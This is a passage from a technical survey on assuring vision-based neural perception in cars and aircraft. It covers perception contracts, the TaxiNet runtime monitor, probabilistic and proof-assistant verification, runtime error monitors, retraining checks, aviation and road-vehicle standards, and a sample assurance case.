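A network's error often depends on the situation, so a single bound may be too crude. A perception contract instead gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of estimates that the network may produce. In the braking example, M(d) is the range from d − 3 to d + 3. Hsieh, Li and colleagues developed a forerunner in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* because they expected full formal verification of perception to remain difficult. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) then generated contracts automatically for a lane-tracking electric vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows, and they report that the contracts generalized well to test images.

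A perception contract has to meet two conditions, which Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state for a region R of safe states:

- Conformance: in every state in R and every environment considered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, any estimate in M(x) leads the controller to keep the system in R.

If the contract allows a larger set of outputs, the network can conform to it more easily, but the system is harder to prove correct. Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary program analysis. Conformance depends on the camera, the weather and the network together, so researchers have checked it on data rather than proving it.

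The contract also needs a declared set of environments. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, use contracts to find such a set for a vision-based landing system. They look for the conditions in which a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal, keeps decreasing as the system runs despite the network's errors.

During operation, the software has no access to the true state x, so it can't look up M(x). Miao and colleagues instead use the contract in reverse, inferring from an estimate the set of states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were true. If the estimated distance is 50 meters and the error is at most 3, the controller uses 47. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, similarly learn a set that contains the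 true value with high probability.

Miao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that follows a lane behind another vehicle, with three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them deliberately severe. The car was safe in all 54 combinations when it was given the true positions, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used the networks' estimates. The correction made it safe in 33 of the other 45, and the corrected runs took 2.8 percent longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

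In the 12 remaining failures, the true state fell outside the inferred set. These failures don't contradict the paper's theorem, which guarantees safety only if conformance holds. On test data, conformance held for 91.2 percent of observations. At ten pictures a second, the other 8.8 percent would mean nearly one violation every second, so this contract is far from a guarantee.

The results also differ by controller. With the same networks, tracks and severe weather, the correction rescued 15 of 15 runs with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. A controller affects where the car goes and therefore what its camera records, so conformance measured with one controller may not hold with another.

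### Working backward from the controller

Engineers can also calculate which errors the controller can tolerate. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for an experimental system that steers aircraft along a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the centerline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centerline's direction. The model divides position and heading into three ranges each, which gives nine possible estimates.

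The method leaves out the camera and the network, and allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. It then works backward from the unsafe states to find the estimates that lead there. Excluding only those leaves the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. The team also extracted rules for single images, such as these:

| True state of the aircraft | Acceptable estimates | Effect on steering |
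|---|---|---|
| right of center, pointing right | 3 of 9 | the controller steers left |
| right of center, pointing straight | 6 of 9 | the controller steers left or goes straight |

These rules allow many wrong estimates because those mistakes don't affect safety. The rules are also easy to review, since they refer to positions and headings instead of units in a network. One of the paper's four authors was at Boeing, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses the rules to help work out requirements for the network.

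They consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, so they turn it into a runtime monitor. The monitor uses only the network's estimates because the true position isn't available on the taxiway. It has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. When the estimates are divided more finely, into 303 possible values, the monitor has 301 states, the model has 92,709, and generating the monitor takes 82 seconds.

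The monitor can guarantee safety from the estimates alone, even if they are all wrong, because the estimates determine the steering commands and the model determines where those commands take the aircraft from a known starting point. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the modeled aircraft can safely reach. In effect, the monitor tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning and aborts before a command that would take it out of bounds. The guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft's motion, not on the network's accuracy. If a gust of wind pushed the aircraft sideways, the monitor's record of its position would be wrong.

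The monitor also interrupts operation. In a calculation using error rates from 11,108 images, the chance of an abort approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

### When the network meets its contract only some of the time

A contract doesn't indicate how dangerous a system is when a component breaks the contract. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates a probability of failure. It reports that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 percent of images in bright light but only 53.87 percent in the dark, so it models each condition separately.

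The method starts by measuring how often the network produces each estimate for each true state. Combining these frequencies with the controller and the aircraft's motion gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. An existing tool can then calculate the chance of the aircraft leaving the taxiway. For example, if a bright stretch ends in failure with probability 0.01 and a following dark stretch with probability 0.10, the combined probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.109. The full method also tracks where the aircraft is when the light changes. Other rules bound the risk when the order of bright and dark stretches is not known in advance.

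The calculation is exact, but its result is only as accurate as the measured frequencies it uses. The model also assumes that each error depends only on the current state, whereas a real network that misreads one picture will often misread the next. An aircraft could therefore drift further than the model predicts.

### Joining a network proof to a program proof

Network verifiers can't reason about how a car moves over time, and proof assistants, which are tools for writing computer-checked proofs, can't handle large networks. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) presents a language that connects the two. An engineer writes the network's specification once, in units such as meters, and the tool translates it into a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement in the proof assistant Agda.

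Their example is a car in a crosswind on a road 6 meters wide. A small network reads the current and previous measurements of the car's position across the road, r and r₀, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c. If the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and each measurement is off by at most 0.25 meters, the car must never leave the road. The contract for the network is that whenever both measurements are within 3.25 meters of the center,

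|c + 2r − r₀| < 1.25.

Marabou proves this for the network, and the Agda proof shows that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. The reason is simple arithmetic. If e and e₀ are the errors in the two measurements and w is the change in the wind, the car's next position is

(c + 2r − r₀) − 2e + e₀ + w.

The car is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 meters from the center, so it is still on the road. The next measurement is then within 3.25 meters, so the contract applies again.

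Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first complete proof of its kind to combine both sorts of tool, and they acknowledge that the example is a toy. The Agda proof assumes that Vehicle correctly reported that the network passed, that arithmetic is exact, and that measurement error stays within a given bound. If the measurements came from a camera, justifying that bound would be the hardest part of the work. Akinwande and colleagues replace this assumption with a generated image, so their proofs depend on the generator instead.

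An existing controller can also serve as the specification. *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) replaces the conventional controller of a Segway robot with a network and describes how to prove that the new system's behavior stays within a constant ε of the old system's. The method combines Marabou with the proof assistant Isabelle. It works for controllers that engineers already trust, but no older pedestrian detector could serve as the standard for a new one.

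### Monitors and fallbacks

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that checks before deployment are often not enough to certify systems that rely on learned perception. A runtime monitor can check the input, the activations or the output, and hand over to a simpler fallback when a check fails. In the braking example, the fallback could be to brake at once. This works if the monitor triggers at the first bad estimate, because the invariant ensures that the car is still more than r meters from the obstacle at that point. Engineers have to show that the fallback is safe from every state in which it might take over. An aircraft can usually stop safely while taxiing, but it needs a different fallback in flight.

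A proof that a layer pattern guarantees a certain output is more useful before the system runs than while it runs. During operation, the software can read the output directly, so checking the pattern provides no further information about it. Beforehand, the proof shows that inputs with this pattern will never trigger a check on that output. Activations are useful during operation only if they help predict whether the output is correct, and the evidence for that is statistical.

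*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) tested such predictions on a network that mislabeled 1,955 of 10,000 small color photographs. One of the tested tools, SelfChecker, compares activations in several layers with those of the training images. Another, Prophecy, uses rules it mined from correct and incorrect outputs.

| Monitor | Mistakes caught | Correct outputs flagged |
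|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 64% | 3% |
| Prophecy | 5% | 2% |
| Prophecy, mined from balanced data | 74% | 18% |

Prophecy improved when the mining data contained a balanced mix of correct and incorrect outputs. Its results are approximate because its two sets of counts include different numbers of mistakes, 1,860 and 2,043. The study also reports rates of 89 and 27 percent for a modified DeepInfer, but these aren't reliable because the underlying counts imply that the same network made 4,401 mistakes.

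With SelfChecker, the system would hand 1,490 of the 10,000 images to the fallback. Of the 8,510 it accepted, 8.3 percent would be wrong, down from 19.6 percent without a monitor. The better version of Prophecy would leave 7.5 percent wrong but hand over about twice as many images.

Neither result would be good enough for emergency braking. At ten pictures a second, false alarms on 3 percent of them would make the car brake needlessly about every three seconds, if the pictures were independent. Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce this, but at 20 m/s the car would travel another 4 meters before reacting, and the controller would need that much extra margin. Running the monitor adds further delay. SelfChecker averaged about 0.14 seconds per image on a 48-core server, during which the car would travel about 2.7 meters. Prophecy took less than 0.003 seconds, and Gopinath and colleagues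 later reduced its checking time on image models by about 70 percent.

Pinconschi and colleagues note that monitors of this kind are mainly suited to inputs that resemble the training data. On a snowy road, a monitor may raise no alarm because the activations resemble those from training, even though the distance estimate is wrong. The monitor also can't measure how often this happens, because the true distance is unknown during driving.

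### When the network or its surroundings change

After retraining, engineers have to check the new network against its contract. The proof about the controller remains valid if the new network meets the same bound. Vehicle helps enforce this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the network's file. If the file changes, the Agda proof fails until someone verifies the network again. But a hash can't detect a change in the surroundings. TaxiNet's accuracy differs greatly between day and night, even though its file stays the same.

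| Change | Check again | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | network proofs, measured error bound, layer patterns, probes, monitor rates | controller proof, if the bound is the same |
| New camera, country or season | measured error bound, probes, monitor rates | controller proof, network proofs over their stated inputs |
| New controller | controller proof, measured error bound | network proofs |
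| Worn brakes or tires | assumed deceleration, and the controller proof if that figure falls | network proofs |
| New chip or software library | agreement between the deployed and verified networks, measured error bound | controller proof |

The measured bound appears in the row for a new controller because the new controller may take the car into different situations, as results from Miao and colleagues suggest. The problem in the last row is rounding, so a contract would need to fix the versions of the software that runs the network, as Ladner and colleagues did for the 2026 competition.

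Claims about a network's internals are the least likely to hold after retraining, so engineers would do better to write the contract in physical quantities, such as distance in meters, and use internal findings as supporting evidence that they can replace. The controller's proof then does not depend on what a particular unit in the network does.

### What standards ask for

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, dates from 2011 and doesn't address machine learning. Developers must trace code back to requirements and test it more thoroughly when failures would be more serious. Tracing is difficult for a neural network because no individual weight implements a requirement. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proof to replace some testing but doesn't require it. Neither document requires an explanation of a trained model.

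The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance includes objectives for explainability, both for the engineers who develop a system and for the people who use it, and allows formal methods as one possible source of evidence. It isn't binding. In November 2025, EASA published a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation.

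SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have worked on a joint standard for the development process, ARP6983/ED-324. It is meant to cover what DO-178C leaves out for machine learning, and it was still a draft in 2025.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It calls for an evidence-backed argument that a vehicle's AI parts are safe, and it covers data, testing and monitoring after release. It doesn't require formal proof.

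The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must also be transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Their technical documentation must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms. These provisions don't mention formal proof, and a developer could satisfy them without identifying a circuit. Most of them don't apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. When the EU adopts new rules on AI under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

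### A sample assurance argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the braking car, the claim might be that in daylight, on dry roads and at 20 m/s, it stops before a stationary obstacle in at least 9,999 of 10,000 approaches. The figures in this argument are invented:

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
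| The routine never underestimates the stopping distance | proved | program proof |
| If every estimate is within 3 meters, the car stops in time | proved | the invariant, for the modeled car |
| The estimates stay within 3 meters throughout an approach | measured | no violation in 30,000 independent test approaches |
| The deployed network is the one that engineers tested | measured | matching file hash and software versions |
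| It is light, and the road is dry | measured | sensors, with braking as the fallback |
| The brakes can shed 5 m/s every second | assumed between services | brake test at each service |
| The first picture is taken more than r meters away | assumed | limits on where the car may drive |
| The test approaches resemble those the car will meet | assumed | review of the test routes |

The third step uses whole approaches because pictures from the same approach aren't independent. With no violations in 30,000 approaches, the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. The two proofs show that a bound on the network's error is enough to keep the car safe, so engineers don't have to test every combination of network and controller behavior separately. The proofs don't improve the 1 in 10,000 figure.

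The last assumption is the hardest to defend, and an explanation of the network could help. Suppose the network estimates distance partly from lane markings that have the same spacing on every test route. It could pass all 30,000 approaches and then get distances wrong on a road with differently spaced markings. If engineers found this mechanism, they could add the spacing to the contract's assumptions, or retrain the network and test it on other roads. Finding no such mechanism would be weaker evidence, because the search might have missed one.
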